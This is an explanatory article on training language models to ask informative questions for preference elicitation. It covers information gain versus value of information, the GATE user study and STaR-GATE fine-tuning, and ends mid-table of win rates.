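# Training language models to ask informative questions for preference elicitation

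## What a question to the user has to achieve

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking, before acting for them. Market researchers and decision analysts have done this for decades with interviews and questionnaires. More recently, AI researchers have studied how language models can do the asking. Models need to ask because people leave a lot out of their requests, and a model that responds at once has to guess the rest.

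*STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe. A vegetarian who wants a dish without meat and a lover of Neapolitan cooking who may be hoping for a traditional lasagne could type the same request. A model that asks nothing will probably offer both the same generic recipe, and models trained for chat tend to answer without asking.

The *questioner* is the model that chooses and words the questions. The *respondent* is whoever answers them, either a person or a second model simulating one. The questioner learns about the respondent's *preference profile* (no meat, little time, a dislike of olives) only through the answers. The *solver* is the model that reads the conversation and writes the recipe, and it may be the same model as the questioner.

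### Effort against mismatch

Every question costs the respondent something, so a questioner cannot simply keep going until it knows everything. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, put the two concerns into one objective: a weighted sum of the respondent's effort and the mismatch between what the person wants and what the model does, averaged over people. In symbols, the questioner should minimise

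$$\mathbb{E}_{H_f}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim E(H_f)}\big[\,\alpha\,C(s)+\beta\,A(f,\hat f(s))\,\big]$$

Here *f* is a function that gives the respondent's verdict on any item, such as a dish or a news article, and *H<sub>f</sub>* is the respondent who holds those preferences. *E* is the questioner's way of asking, and *s* is the resulting specification, usually a transcript of questions and answers. The solver reads *s* and acts on its estimate of the respondent's preferences, written with a hat. *C* measures effort, for instance the number of words the respondent typed. *A* measures mismatch, for instance the average gap between the respondent's ratings and the solver's predictions over a set of test items. The weights α and β set the relative importance of effort and mismatch.

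The outer average runs over all users, so a method that suits most people but fails a small group is penalized only in proportion to that group's size. The exchange rate between users' time and better results is also a choice that no experiment can settle, because it depends on how much a minute of someone's time is worth compared with a better recipe. Li and colleagues avoided this choice by giving every method five minutes with each participant and comparing only how well the solver then predicted that person's judgements.

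The objective scores a conversation after it ends. The questioner cannot use it directly to choose the next question without knowing *f*. To compare questions in advance, the questioner needs an estimate of what the respondent might want and how likely each possibility is.

### What an answer reveals

The *belief* is a probability distribution over the preference profiles the user might have. Suppose that users fall into four equally common types: vegans, vegetarians who eat cheese, meat eaters who eat both cheese and pork, and meat eaters who eat cheese but not pork. Before the model asks any questions, the belief assigns each type a probability of 1/4.

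Bayes' rule updates the belief after an answer. Write θ for the profile, *q* for the question and *y* for the answer. Then

$$p(\theta\mid q,y)=\frac{p(y\mid\theta,q)\,p(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}p(y\mid\theta',q)\,p(\theta')}$$

The questioner multiplies each type's old probability by the chance that a person of that type would give this answer, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. A "yes" to "Do you eat meat?" rules out the vegans and the vegetarians and leaves the other two types with probability 1/2 each.

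*Entropy* measures how much uncertainty a belief contains:

$$H[p]=-\sum_{\theta}p(\theta)\log_2 p(\theta)$$

The unit is the bit. Four equally likely types have an entropy of 2 bits, two equally likely types have 1 bit, and certainty has 0. The *expected information gain* (EIG) of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer, with each possible answer weighted by its probability:

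$$\mathrm{EIG}(q)=H[p(\theta)]-\mathbb{E}_{y}\,H[p(\theta\mid q,y)]$$

"Do you eat meat?" splits the four user types two against two. Either answer leaves 1 bit of the original 2, so the expected information gain (EIG) is 1 bit. "Do you eat pork?" splits them one against three. A "yes" comes a quarter of the time and identifies the user's type, a gain of 2 bits. A "no" leaves three types possible and gains only 0.42 bit. The EIG is the weighted average, 0.81 bit, so the question about meat is the better first question.

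These figures assume that people answer correctly. Suppose instead that one answer in ten is wrong, because the respondent misread the question or clicked carelessly. A "yes" to the meat question then leaves the two meat-eating types with a probability of 0.45 each and the other two with 0.05 each. The entropy is now 1.47 bits, so the 10% error rate reduces the information gain by nearly half, from 1 bit to 0.53.

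*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) gives an equivalent form of EIG that explains the drop. EIG equals the questioner's uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the questioner already knew the profile. A good question therefore has an answer that the questioner cannot predict but the respondent can give reliably. Vague questions fail even when the questioner knows little about the topic, because the respondent cannot answer them reliably.

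*Bayesian experimental design* means choosing each question to maximise its expected usefulness, usually measured by EIG, under an explicit probability model. Rainforth and colleagues concede that the method's effectiveness depends on how closely the model matches reality, and that simpler rules of thumb can do better when nobody can build an accurate one. This is a serious condition for a language model talking to a stranger, because it needs a source for the types, their frequencies and the error rate.

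### Information is not the same as usefulness

EIG does not account for what the solver will do with the answer, so it can be low for a useful question. As a second example, suppose 10% of users are vegetarian and the solver must choose between a meat dish and a vegetarian one. The right dish scores 1. Meat scores 0 for a vegetarian, and a vegetarian dish scores 0.6 for anyone else. Serving everyone meat scores 0.9 on average, and serving everyone the vegetarian dish scores 0.64. If the questioner asks about diet first, every user gets the right dish and the average rises to 1.0. Yet the answer provides only 0.47 bits of information, because the questioner could already guess it correctly nine times out of ten.

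Suppose half of all users were born in the first half of the year. Asking a user whether they were yields a full bit of information but does not improve the dish. A questioner that maximised EIG over the entire profile, including birthdays, would ask this question first.

*Expected value of information* (EVOI) corrects for this. In *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019) define it for recommender systems as the expected quality of the best recommendation after the user answers, minus the expected quality of the best recommendation now. They argue that criteria based on the amount of information are inadequate because often only a small part of that information is relevant to the decision. The table compares the two measures on several questions in the dish example.

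| Question | EIG | Gain in average score |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you vegetarian?", always a correct answer | 0.47 bit | 0.10 |
| The same question, 90% of answers correct | 0.21 bit | 0.05 |
| An indirect hint about diet, right 75% of the time | 0.07 bit | 0 |
| A 50/50 trait with no effect on the dish | 1 bit | 0 |
| A 50/50 preference for one pasta shape, worth 0.02 to each person | 1 bit | 0.01 |

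The hint about diet has no value, even though it concerns the right subject. With these scores, the solver should switch to the vegetarian dish only when the probability that the user is vegetarian exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. A hint that points towards vegetarianism raises that probability from 10% to only 25%, so the solver serves meat either way. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states the general condition for assistants that may also need permission to act. An answer cannot have positive information value if it doesn't change the assistant's belief, what the assistant is authorized to do, or the value of its later actions.

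One possible fix is to keep EIG but change its target, since Rainforth and colleagues note that it can be defined for almost any quantity, including later predictions. If θ stands for the right dish instead of the whole profile, the birthday question falls to zero bits. This is only a partial fix because the pasta-shape question still scores a full bit for an improvement of 0.01. EIG measures uncertainty about the right choice, not how much worse a wrong choice would be.

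Many systems use EIG anyway, for three reasons. It doesn't require scoring outcomes, which is hard when the product is free-form text. Maximising EVOI also takes a lot of computation. A shop with a million items has about 500 billion pairs it could ask a customer to compare, and the value of each comparison depends on the best recommendation after every possible reply. Finally, people usually compute EVOI only one question ahead. Two independent hints of the kind in the table that both suggest a vegetarian would raise the probability of one to 50% and change the dish, so the pair is worth about 0.03. EVOI computed one question ahead gives the first hint no value, so the system never gets to the second, whereas EIG gives the first hint some value.

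*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested the difference in language-model assistants. Its system, REVOIR, keeps a short weighted list of guesses about what the user means. It simulates the user's answer to a candidate question under each guess, estimates how good its response would then be, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of the exchange. The paper compares REVOIR with a version that differs only in maximising EIG. Both worked on ambiguous factual questions from a dataset of 2,000, with a language model playing the user.

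When the assistant had only one chance to answer, the EIG version and a version that kept asking until its uncertainty fell below a threshold both came close to REVOIR in correctness. With GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. In another test, on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR had the best overall result when the penalty per question exceeded 0.008 on the 0-to-1 correctness scale, and came second when there was no penalty. Reasoning about value therefore helped mostly by leaving out questions that weren't worth asking. The tests didn't involve real users, whose limited patience is the main reason to leave questions out.

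The same experiments also test an alternative to asking that the pasta example leaves out. A user can often look at a wrong answer and correct it, which also provides information. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the simulated users do this, REVOIR on Llama-3.1-8B asked fewer questions than the other methods and needed fewer questions and corrections in total. The case for asking first is much stronger when a mistake is hard to undo. A bad recipe is easy to correct, but an order may be impossible to change once it has gone to the butcher.

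### Where the Bayesian approach comes from

The distinction between information and usefulness dates from the early mathematical work on the subject. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, took entropy from Claude Shannon's theory of communication and used it to compare scientific experiments. He intended the measure for cases where the object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". According to the survey *Optimal experimental design* (2024), José Bernardo first justified the measure in terms of decisions in 1979. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) had used both probabilities and economic stakes to derive the value of removing an uncertainty. A model that asks questions in order to act for a user is closer to Howard's case than to Lindley's, because it needs the answers to make decisions.

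Marketing researchers developed their own method, conjoint analysis, which infers how people trade off a product's features from their reactions to whole products. Green, Krieger and Wind (2001), in *Thirty Years of Conjoint Analysis*, trace it to a 1964 paper on measurement by Luce and Tukey and to the first article on it in a marketing journal, by Green and Rao in 1971. They describe a study of credit cards with 12 features and 186,624 possible combinations. The designers reduced these to 64 cards, and each respondent judged eight. In the mid-1980s, Richard Johnson's adaptive conjoint analysis ran the interview on a computer and chose later comparisons based on earlier replies.

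Machine learning researchers developed a similar idea called active learning, in which a program picks from a pool of unlabelled examples the one whose label would be most informative. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) combines the two lines of research, using entropy to choose which products a person should compare next.

Results from this period already showed that the generic information criterion could perform poorly. *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2013) used several criteria to decide whose ranking of a set of alternatives to collect next. On artificial data in which people's tastes had a large shared component, the standard criterion for gaining Shannon information did worse than picking people at random. Few of the differences were statistically significant, and on real rankings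 of sushi there were no significant differences for personalised choice, so the results justify caution about the criterion but not much more.

All these methods need someone to list the features beforehand. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) identifies this as the obstacle to using them in open-ended tasks, where finding the relevant features is difficult. A language model can ask about anything and interpret a free-form reply, but it lacks the explicit belief that the calculations above rely on.

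### What learned questioning has to beat

A model trained to ask questions should do better than three simpler baselines, and the choice of baseline can change whether a method is judged to work.

*Asking nothing* means the solver responds to the request alone. In the dish example, a cautious solver that gives everyone the vegetarian recipe scores 0.64, and asking about diet appears to add 0.36.

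*Serving the population average* also involves no questions, but the solver knows what past users liked and follows their mean preferences. It serves meat and scores 0.9, so a question can add only 0.10. Most of the apparent benefit of asking in the previous comparison came from the solver not knowing the users as a group, and a company with records of past customers could get that part without asking any questions.

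*A fixed questionnaire* gives everyone the same questions in the same order, regardless of their answers. "Are you vegetarian?" on a printed form scores 1.0 here, which is the most any questioner could score. A learned questioner can improve on a good form only through adaptivity, which is how often two different answers to a question lead to different next questions.

Adaptivity helps when the best follow-up depends on the previous answer. In the example of the four types of eater, if there is time for two of the three questions about meat, cheese and pork, any fixed pair yields 1.5 bits. Asking "Do you eat meat?" first, then asking about pork if the answer is yes and cheese if it is no, yields the full 2 bits, because nobody has to answer a question whose answer is already clear. Rainforth and colleagues describe adaptive designs as usually more effective than designs that fix every step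 in advance.

How much adaptive questions help depends on the respondents. Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004), in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, noted that most studies of this type still gave all respondents the same questions, or divided or randomised them without regard to anyone's answers. Their own method tracked all the preferences consistent with a respondent's choices so far and picked the next question to rule out roughly half of them, much as the meat question does. In simulations it did best when respondents differed widely and answered accurately. When people are much alike or answer carelessly, the last reply provides less useful information for choosing a follow-up, so adaptive questions have less advantage over the printed form.

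## Prompting a model to interview the user

The simplest way to build a questioner is to instruct an existing language model to ask questions. Li and colleagues named this approach generative active task elicitation (GATE) in an October 2023 preprint and published a revised version at ICLR 2025. GATE needs no training. One prompt makes a general-purpose model the questioner, and another makes it the solver. Anyone who trains a questioner has to show that it outperforms GATE, because writing a prompt takes almost no effort.

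### Where GATE fits among older methods

Li and colleagues use two axes to classify methods for telling a machine what someone wants. The first is whether the method is passive, meaning the person supplies everything at once, or interactive, meaning later requests can depend on earlier replies. The second is whether the method collects examples, such as articles marked "would read" or "would not read", or lets the person use ordinary language.

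A system can learn a person's preferences from labelled examples or from ordinary language, either passively or through interaction. Three of these four combinations existed before GATE. In ordinary supervised learning, the person labels a batch of examples and a program learns from them. In active learning, the program chooses the examples one at a time. A user who writes instructions for a chatbot uses ordinary language without interaction. GATE combines ordinary language with interaction.

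The argument for having a model interview the user is that questions can bring up preferences that examples and written instructions miss. For example, a reader who enjoys articles about tennis might follow the professional circuit or might want a better serve, and a handful of liked articles won't show which. They also won't show whether the reader would enjoy tennis satire. The reader could explain all this in a written instruction, but only if they think of it without being asked.

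### Three kinds of question

Li and colleagues tested three versions of GATE, which differ in what the questioner may ask.

- **Generated examples.** The model invents an item and asks for a verdict on it, for instance whether the respondent would read an article called "The Art of Fusion Cuisine". Concrete cases are easy to judge and can raise points the respondent had not considered. The paper calls this generative active learning, because the model writes the examples instead of drawing them from an existing pool.
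- **Yes/no questions.** "Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?" covers a whole category at once and still takes little effort to answer.
- **Open-ended questions.** The model might ask which hobbies the respondent enjoys and why. One reply can reveal a great deal, but the question may be too broad or too hard to answer.

Respondents could type freely in all three versions, and many said more than the question required. One participant, asked about political news, replied that they tried to avoid politics but sometimes liked political articles. Another said that stealing bread from a closed shop was wrong if you could afford to buy it, because breaking in would damage the shop. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, but these replies also contain a qualification or a reason that the solver can apply to other cases.

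GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, wrote the questions. At each turn, its prompt contained a description of the task, the conversation so far and an instruction to write the most informative question it could. Each question also had to be short, free of jargon and about something not yet covered. For articles, the prompt included a further instruction to "go for breadth rather than depth".

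This amounts to asking in plain English for a question with high expected information gain. But GATE doesn't calculate this gain, and the model keeps no explicit belief about the respondent. The quality of the questions depends on what GPT-4 had learned about people and their tastes.

Li and colleagues first let the model converse freely, but it repeated itself, became incoherent or drifted off task by following the respondent's latest remark. Restricting it to one type of question reduced these problems, which is partly why they compare three narrow question formats instead of testing one flexible interviewer.

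### From the conversation to a prediction

After the questions end, GPT-4 acts as the solver. For each test item, its prompt contains the complete transcript and that item, which is something the respondent has not discussed, such as a new article. The model returns its probability, from 0 to 1, that the respondent would say yes to the item.

The only information about the person in the solver's prompt is the transcript or, for people who wrote a paragraph instead of answering questions, that paragraph. The solver is the same in both cases. However, the comparison measures questioning and interpretation together, so even an excellent question won't improve the result if the solver misreads the reply.

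### The study with 388 people

Li and colleagues registered their experiments and analyses in advance. They recruited 388 English speakers in the United States, mostly through Prolific, a site that supplies paid research participants, and partly from university computer science programmes for one of the tasks. Each participant used one method on one task for up to five minutes, then judged a set of test items that the solver also judged. There were three tasks:

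- **Articles.** Participants said which of 16 newspaper and magazine articles they would like to read, going by the website, title and a short description.
- **Bread.** Participants judged whether stealing a loaf of bread would be acceptable in each of 28 situations. The researchers wrote these to touch on a range of moral theories, including utilitarianism and virtue ethics.
- **Emails.** Participants decided which of 54 strings looked like well-formed email addresses. The researchers based these on a technical standard and included unusual characters, lengths and domains.

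Unlike the other tasks, the email task concerns what people believe about a format more than what they want. Li and colleagues presented it in the preprint as a way to gather software requirements, but in the ICLR version they described it as a way to find out what someone already understands, for example before teaching them.

On all three tasks, the main baseline for GATE was a paragraph in which participants described their preferences. The article task had two more baselines because only it had a ready supply of examples, a set of 160,000 news articles. One group labelled articles drawn at random. Another labelled articles chosen by pool-based active learning, in which a program sorted the articles into 15 clusters of similar texts and took one from each cluster in turn.

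That last baseline is less interactive than its name suggests. It ensures variety by moving to the next cluster each time, whatever the participant said about the previous article. In tests with simulated respondents, Li and colleagues also tried choosing the articles whose labels the model predicted with the least confidence, and found no significant difference from random or varied selection. A more responsive version might therefore have done no better, but the study did not test one on people.

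### How the study scored the questions

The score starts from p(correct), the probability that the solver assigns to the answer the person actually gave. If the solver gives a 0.8 chance that someone would read an article, p(correct) is 0.8 when the person says yes and 0.2 when they say no. The researchers asked for probabilities because, in pilot tests that required a yes or no, the solver sometimes gave the same answer to every question in the test set.

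They then measured how quickly p(correct) rose. After each minute, they gave the solver the conversation up to that point and recorded how much p(correct) had changed since the start. The final score is the area under the resulting curve.

Suppose the average p(correct) is 0.55 before any questions, and two questioners both raise it to 0.65 in five minutes. The fast one achieves the whole gain of 0.10 in the first minute, while the steady one adds 0.02 every minute. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area above the 0.55 baseline of 0.45 for the fast questioner and 0.25 for the steady one. The fast questioner scores higher because its gain comes earlier, so a user could have stopped after a minute without losing any of it.

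Li and colleagues did not count time spent waiting for GPT-4 to respond. When this left a curve short of five minutes, they extended its last value to the five-minute mark. Excluding the delays is a fair way to measure the respondent's effort, though users of a real product would have to wait through them.

A more serious problem is that average p(correct) rewards confidence. If a reader would like seven of ten similar articles, a solver that gives each article a probability of 0.7 scores an average of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A solver that gives each a probability of 1 scores 0.70, even though it is no better at identifying the three the reader would reject. Some of a measured gain could therefore come from the solver making more confident predictions after a conversation.

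Li and colleagues also report AUROC, which avoids this problem. It is the chance that the solver gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen item the person accepted than to one they rejected, so raising every probability leaves it unchanged. The results followed the same general pattern on this measure, but the improvements were smaller, especially for open-ended questions, and varied much more between participants. Li and colleagues suggest that poorly calibrated probabilities caused this. The results would also be expected if part of the main gain came from confidence.

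### What was significant

To compare two methods, Li and colleagues used permutation tests, which repeatedly shuffle participants between the groups and measure how often chance alone produces a gap at least as large as the real one. They called a difference significant if fewer than 5% of shuffles produced such a gap. The table gives the results on the main measure.

| Task | GATE compared with asking nothing | Open-ended questions compared with the baselines |
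|---|---|---|
| Articles | All three question types significantly better | Significantly better than written paragraphs, random examples and clustered examples |
| Bread | All three question types significantly better | No significant difference from written paragraphs |
| Emails | All three better, but only generated examples significantly | Significantly better than written paragraphs |

The paper shows the sizes of these gains as bars on a chart and does not state them as numbers.

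The evidence is strongest for articles, where open-ended questions beat every alternative. People's reading habits vary widely, and a hobby mentioned in one reply is relevant to many articles.

On the email task, open-ended questions significantly outperformed written paragraphs but were not significantly better than asking nothing. The paragraphs slightly reduced the solver's accuracy, which made them an easy baseline to beat. One participant wrote that addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu", so the solver would have done better to ignore the stated rule. Li and colleagues suggest that people lack a clear view of their own preferences in technical matters, but they acknowledge that the drop may be noise.

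In the preprint, Li and colleagues report that GATE improved on the written paragraph in 7 of 10 settings by the area measure and in 6 of 10 by the final value of p(correct). Yes/no questions were the most consistent format and did better than the paragraph on every task, but the difference on the bread task was not significant.

GATE's advantage was partly speed. When Li and colleagues looked only at the final p(correct) after five minutes, GATE generally stayed ahead, but fewer of the differences were significant. They conclude that GATE gets most of its benefit early and then levels off, so longer questioning may not be worthwhile. The case for answering questions is therefore stronger for a user with one minute to spare than for one willing to spend five minutes writing a careful paragraph.

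### Changing the model

The researchers later gave the same transcripts to a newer solver, GPT-4o. Open-ended questions still beat every baseline on articles, but fell behind on emails. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o being more sensitive to noisy answers.

Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o misinterprets some answers. In one example, a participant answered "no" when asked whether an email address should contain a full stop after the @ sign, then accepted "user@domain.edu". GPT-4 predicted this correctly, but GPT-4o predicted a rejection. Taken literally, the participant's answer meant only that the full stop was unnecessary, which is consistent with accepting an address that has one. The wrong prediction may be due as much to GPT-4o's interpretation as to the answer itself. Either way, whether open-ended questions work best for emails depends on which model interprets the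 answers.

Another check replaced GPT-4 with Mixtral, a smaller model with publicly available weights, on the article task only. It compared questions from Mixtral, questions from GPT-4 and written paragraphs, with each model acting as solver for all three. The paper calls the questions open-ended in one place and yes/no in another. Mixtral performed about as well as GPT-4 both as questioner and as solver, so the approach did not depend on the best model available at the time.

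Mixtral tended to stay on one topic. When a respondent mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction in the first reply, it asked about survival, emergency shelters and food storage for more than ten turns. When the respondent eventually asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked whether they had read any articles on how running builds resilience in a post-apocalyptic scenario. The questions were adaptive in the sense that each followed from the conversation, but they elicited almost no new information, even though the prompt had told Mixtral to favour breadth.

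### Effort, and whether the questions changed people's minds

After the elicitation stage, participants rated its mental demand from 1 to 7. They generally found the interactive methods less demanding than writing a paragraph, particularly when they only had to label examples or answer yes/no questions. This creates a trade-off within GATE, because open-ended questions did best on articles but were not the easiest to answer. The trade-off remains despite the five-minute limit, which equalises time but not effort.

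Further ratings suggest that people overlook things when they write unaided. Participants who wrote paragraphs about articles rated their coverage of the important issues at 5.3 out of 7 on average, then at 3.9 after they saw the test items. On the bread task, the average fell from 5.4 to 4.8. Participants also reported that GATE raised new considerations, more so for bread and emails than for articles.

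A question that raises new considerations might also change what someone thinks. This would distort the results if the conversation made people easier to predict instead of revealing preferences they already had. To check for this, Li and colleagues compared the share of participants who said yes to each test item after GATE with the share who said yes after writing a paragraph, and found that the shares were similar.

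The check can detect a shift only if it moves a whole group in the same direction. If a conversation made some people stricter about stealing and others more lenient, the averages could stay the same. The comparison group had also just spent several minutes thinking about the topic, so it doesn't show what people would have said with no preparation. Participants could look back at their earlier answers while judging the test items. The researchers told them to follow their intuition when it conflicted with those answers, but could not verify that they did.

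### Small groups and missing baselines

The groups were small, with 30 or 31 participants per method on the article and bread tasks. On the email task, 26 people wrote paragraphs and only 19 or 20 answered each type of question. With 30 people per group, a difference must be about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of research, for a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The study found no difference on the bread task, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. Li and colleagues acknowledge the lack of statistical power. They also note that all their participants were English speakers from the United States, and that one question about bread is a very simple test of moral judgement.

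The study also omits two of the most important baselines for judging a questioner. In the no-question condition, GPT-4 had to predict a participant's answers without knowing anything about that person or how other participants had answered. The test items had an average entropy of 0.77 bit across participants. Always predicting the majority answer would have been right between about 62% and 78% of the time, depending on how the disagreement was spread over the items. A solver that knew the population average might therefore have matched some of GATE's gain.

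No group answered a fixed list of good questions either, so no comparison isolated the effect of being asked questions. Unlike the written paragraph, GATE prompted people with questions and chose later questions based on earlier replies, and the results cannot separate the effect of the prompting from that of the adaptation.

Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, tested a much longer interview against both kinds of baseline. A prompted DeepSeek model asked 46 adults ten main questions and three to five follow-ups based on their replies. The participants then answered 25 questions about everyday dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict their answers. It was right 40.0% of the time with the full interview and 39.2% with no information about the person. Predicting the most common answer among the other participants was right 40.7% of the time.

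For 26 of these people, Su and colleagues also replaced the adaptive follow-ups with four fixed ones. Accuracy was 40.2% with the adaptive questions and 39.4% with the fixed ones, a difference well within the margin of error. They then had another model examine the wrong predictions on the multiple-choice questions. For 85% of them, that model found nothing in the interview that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives.

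These results do not contradict GATE's gains over asking nothing, because the two interviews covered different subjects. An hour of personal questions can be less useful than five minutes of questions about the decision itself. Li and colleagues told GPT-4 which judgements it needed to learn about, such as when stealing bread is acceptable, while the DeepSeek interviewer asked about ten broad psychological domains. The DeepSeek transcripts did help GPT-5 identify people's self-reported personality types, but very little of the information in them was relevant to the dilemmas.

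### What a prompt cannot correct

Li and colleagues define an objective that balances user effort against mismatch with the user's preferences, but GATE never optimises it. The prompt tells the model to ask informative questions, and no later step checks whether the answers helped the solver. If a question wastes one user's time, the model is just as likely to ask the next user the same question.

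The paper suggests adding an explicit measure of uncertainty. Handa and colleagues later did this in a system called OPEN, which they compared with open-ended questions written by a language model. Another remedy is to score questions by how much their answers improved the final response, then train the model to ask more of the useful ones. STaR-GATE, the source of the pasta example, does this by fine-tuning a model on its own best questions.

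## Fine-tuning a model on its own most useful questions

STaR-GATE gives the model that asks the questions feedback that prompting does not provide. The model holds many practice conversations, and Andukuri and colleagues fine-tune it on the ones that would have helped most with the final response. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller, specialised set of texts.

The idea comes from work on reasoning. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning on thousands of problems. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the model on it, and repeated the process with the improved model. They only had to check the final answers, not grade the reasoning itself.

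The value of a question such as "Do you eat meat?" depends on the user and the request, so it can't be marked against an answer key. Andukuri and colleagues therefore judge a conversation by how much it raises the probability of a good final response. This requires an example of a good response for every combination of user and request.

### Invented users and gold responses

The researchers took 550 requests from an open dataset of requests to assistants, such as how to prepare for a job interview. GPT-4 wrote 110 personas, short biographies of invented people, to serve as the preference profiles. One describes Zara, an astrophysicist at a research facility in the Andes. She learnt to sail from her father in Croatia and exchanges letters with a stranger who sent her a message in a bottle.

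The two training sets each had 250 requests and 50 personas, and the test set had 50 requests and 10 personas. Pairing every request with every persona in the same set gives 12,500 + 12,500 + 500 = 25,500 pairs. For each pair, GPT-4 used the persona and the request to write a *gold response* of at most ten sentences.

Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model with publicly available weights, was both the questioner and the solver. A larger model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, played the respondent. It had the persona in its prompt and instructions to keep its answers under three sentences.

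The gold responses determine which questions count as useful. Zara's includes practical advice to check her internet connection, since she will probably have to do the interview remotely. It also compares unexpected interview questions to her mysterious letters and suggests a routine that relaxes her as sailing does, but these touches are mostly decoration. A questioner that asks about hobbies gets credit because GPT-4 tends to mention hobbies, whether or not a real job applicant would want this.

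### One round of training

Each round has five steps:

1. For every pair in one training set, the current questioner holds ten conversations with the respondent. Each has at most three questions, and the researchers vary the length so that the model doesn't get used to one.
2. The original, untrained questioner reads each conversation and calculates how probable it finds the gold response.
3. The researchers keep the conversation with the highest probability and discard the other nine.
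4. The current questioner reads the conversation they kept and writes a final response to the request.
5. The researchers fine-tune the original model on these conversations and responses. The result is the questioner for the next round, which uses the other training set.

Andukuri and colleagues ran three rounds. In symbols, with *t* for the request, *g* for the gold response and *s<sub>c</sub>* for conversation number *c*, the selection in steps 2 and 3 is

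$$s^{*}=\arg\max_{c\in\{1,\dots,10\}}\ \log p_{\text{original}}(g\mid t,s_c)$$

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities the model gives to each successive token (a word or part of a word). Subtracting the response's log-probability without any conversation would turn this score into the realised information gain of the whole conversation.

Suppose a user who asks for a pasta recipe avoids meat and olives and has twenty minutes to cook. The gold response is a 150-token recipe that fits these constraints. This table uses invented log-probabilities and shows four conversations instead of ten.

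| Conversation | Log-probability of the gold response |
|---|---|
| No conversation | −230 |
| "Which wine will you serve?" "I haven't decided." | −229 |
| "Do you eat meat?" "No." | −214 |
| "What do you avoid, and how long do you have?" "I don't eat meat." | −213 |
| "What do you avoid, and how long do you have?" "Meat and olives, and I have twenty minutes." | −198 |

The researchers would keep the last conversation, because it makes the gold response about nine million times as probable as the meat question does. This ratio comes from making each of the response's 150 tokens only about 11% more probable on average.

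The example also shows three weaknesses in the selection. First, the same double question appears twice, but it enters the training data only when the reply is more forthcoming. Second, the meat question is much better than the wine question, but the model learns nothing from either. Third, the score does not penalize effort, so a questioner can do well by asking several things at once.

In the paper's sample conversations, the untrained model asks Zara about her industry, the role and the company culture. The trained model asks in a single turn about her professional background, the industry, her strengths, her weaknesses and what attracts her to the employer. This is only one pair of conversations, but the scoring encourages asking about many things at once, even though the model is prompted to keep its questions bite-sized.

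The original model scores every conversation, so scores are comparable across versions. If each new version scored its own conversations, the scores could rise because the model had become better at predicting GPT-4's style. Fine-tuning also restarts from the original model each time, as Zelikman and colleagues did to avoid overfitting, where a model learns the details of its training examples too closely. Alternating between the two training sets serves a similar purpose, because the model doesn't generate new conversations for the requests and personas it has just trained on.

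### Masked answers and added responses

A transcript contains both sides of the conversation, but the questioner should learn to write only its own. During fine-tuning, the model predicts each token of the text, and the *loss* measures how far off its predictions are. Andukuri and colleagues mask the respondent's answers, leaving them out of the loss. The model still reads the answers, so it can learn to ask a follow-up, but it isn't trained to predict them. Without the mask, it might learn to invent answers instead of waiting for them.

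Step 4 addresses the risk that a model trained only on questions will forget how to do anything else. It adds a final response to each conversation, which shows the model that the questions come to an end. The current questioner writes this response, always using its most probable wording. This discourages the next version from changing how it responds, which is why Andukuri and colleagues call it regularisation.

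They tested both alternatives. When they fine-tuned the model on questions alone, the quality of its final responses fell with each round. When Zara asked for advice on the job interview, the model replied with more questions.

The second alternative trained the model on the gold responses, which are better written than its own. Performance fell at first and then recovered only to the level of the untrained model. In one conversation, the trained model told Zara to practise her interview answers with her pet python, Nimbus, although she has no python. GPT-4 wrote the gold responses with access to the full persona, so they contain personal details that never came up in the conversations. A model trained to imitate them learns to state such details without having been given them. Gold responses are therefore useful for choosing conversations but not as training text.

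### The 72% win rate

Andukuri and colleagues compared the trained model's final responses with the untrained model's on the held-out requests and personas. Each model based its response on a conversation it had held itself. GPT-4 read the persona and both responses, in random order, and chose the one that better suited the persona's background and preferences. After two rounds of training, the trained model won 72% of about 300 comparisons, with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, where 50% would mean no difference.

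The untrained model also asked questions, using a prompt much like the ones in GATE. The 72% therefore measures what training adds to prompting for this small model, not the benefit of asking questions over not asking. GPT-4 wrote the personas and the gold responses and judged the results, so any bias it has toward personal touches affects all three.

A separate control tested whether the conversations were useful because they revealed personal information. Andukuri and colleagues had the respondent answer as a different persona, then measured the log-probability of the gold response for the original one. The log-probability was much lower than with the right persona, so personal information clearly mattered. But even with the wrong persona it rose from round to round, which means that some of the improvement didn't depend on information about the particular person.

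The researchers attribute this to overlap between personas. For example, a bistro owner and a semi-retired criminal profiler both like music and cooking. Another possible reason is that the trained questions bring out details that matter to most people who make the request. The paper plots these results without giving the numbers, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was specific to each person.

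The next table collects the win rates from the main experiment and its variations, all against the untrained model.

| Variation | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full method, with Mixtral-8x7B as the respondent | 72% after two rounds |
| Mistral-7B as the respondent in the test | 65% after two rounds |
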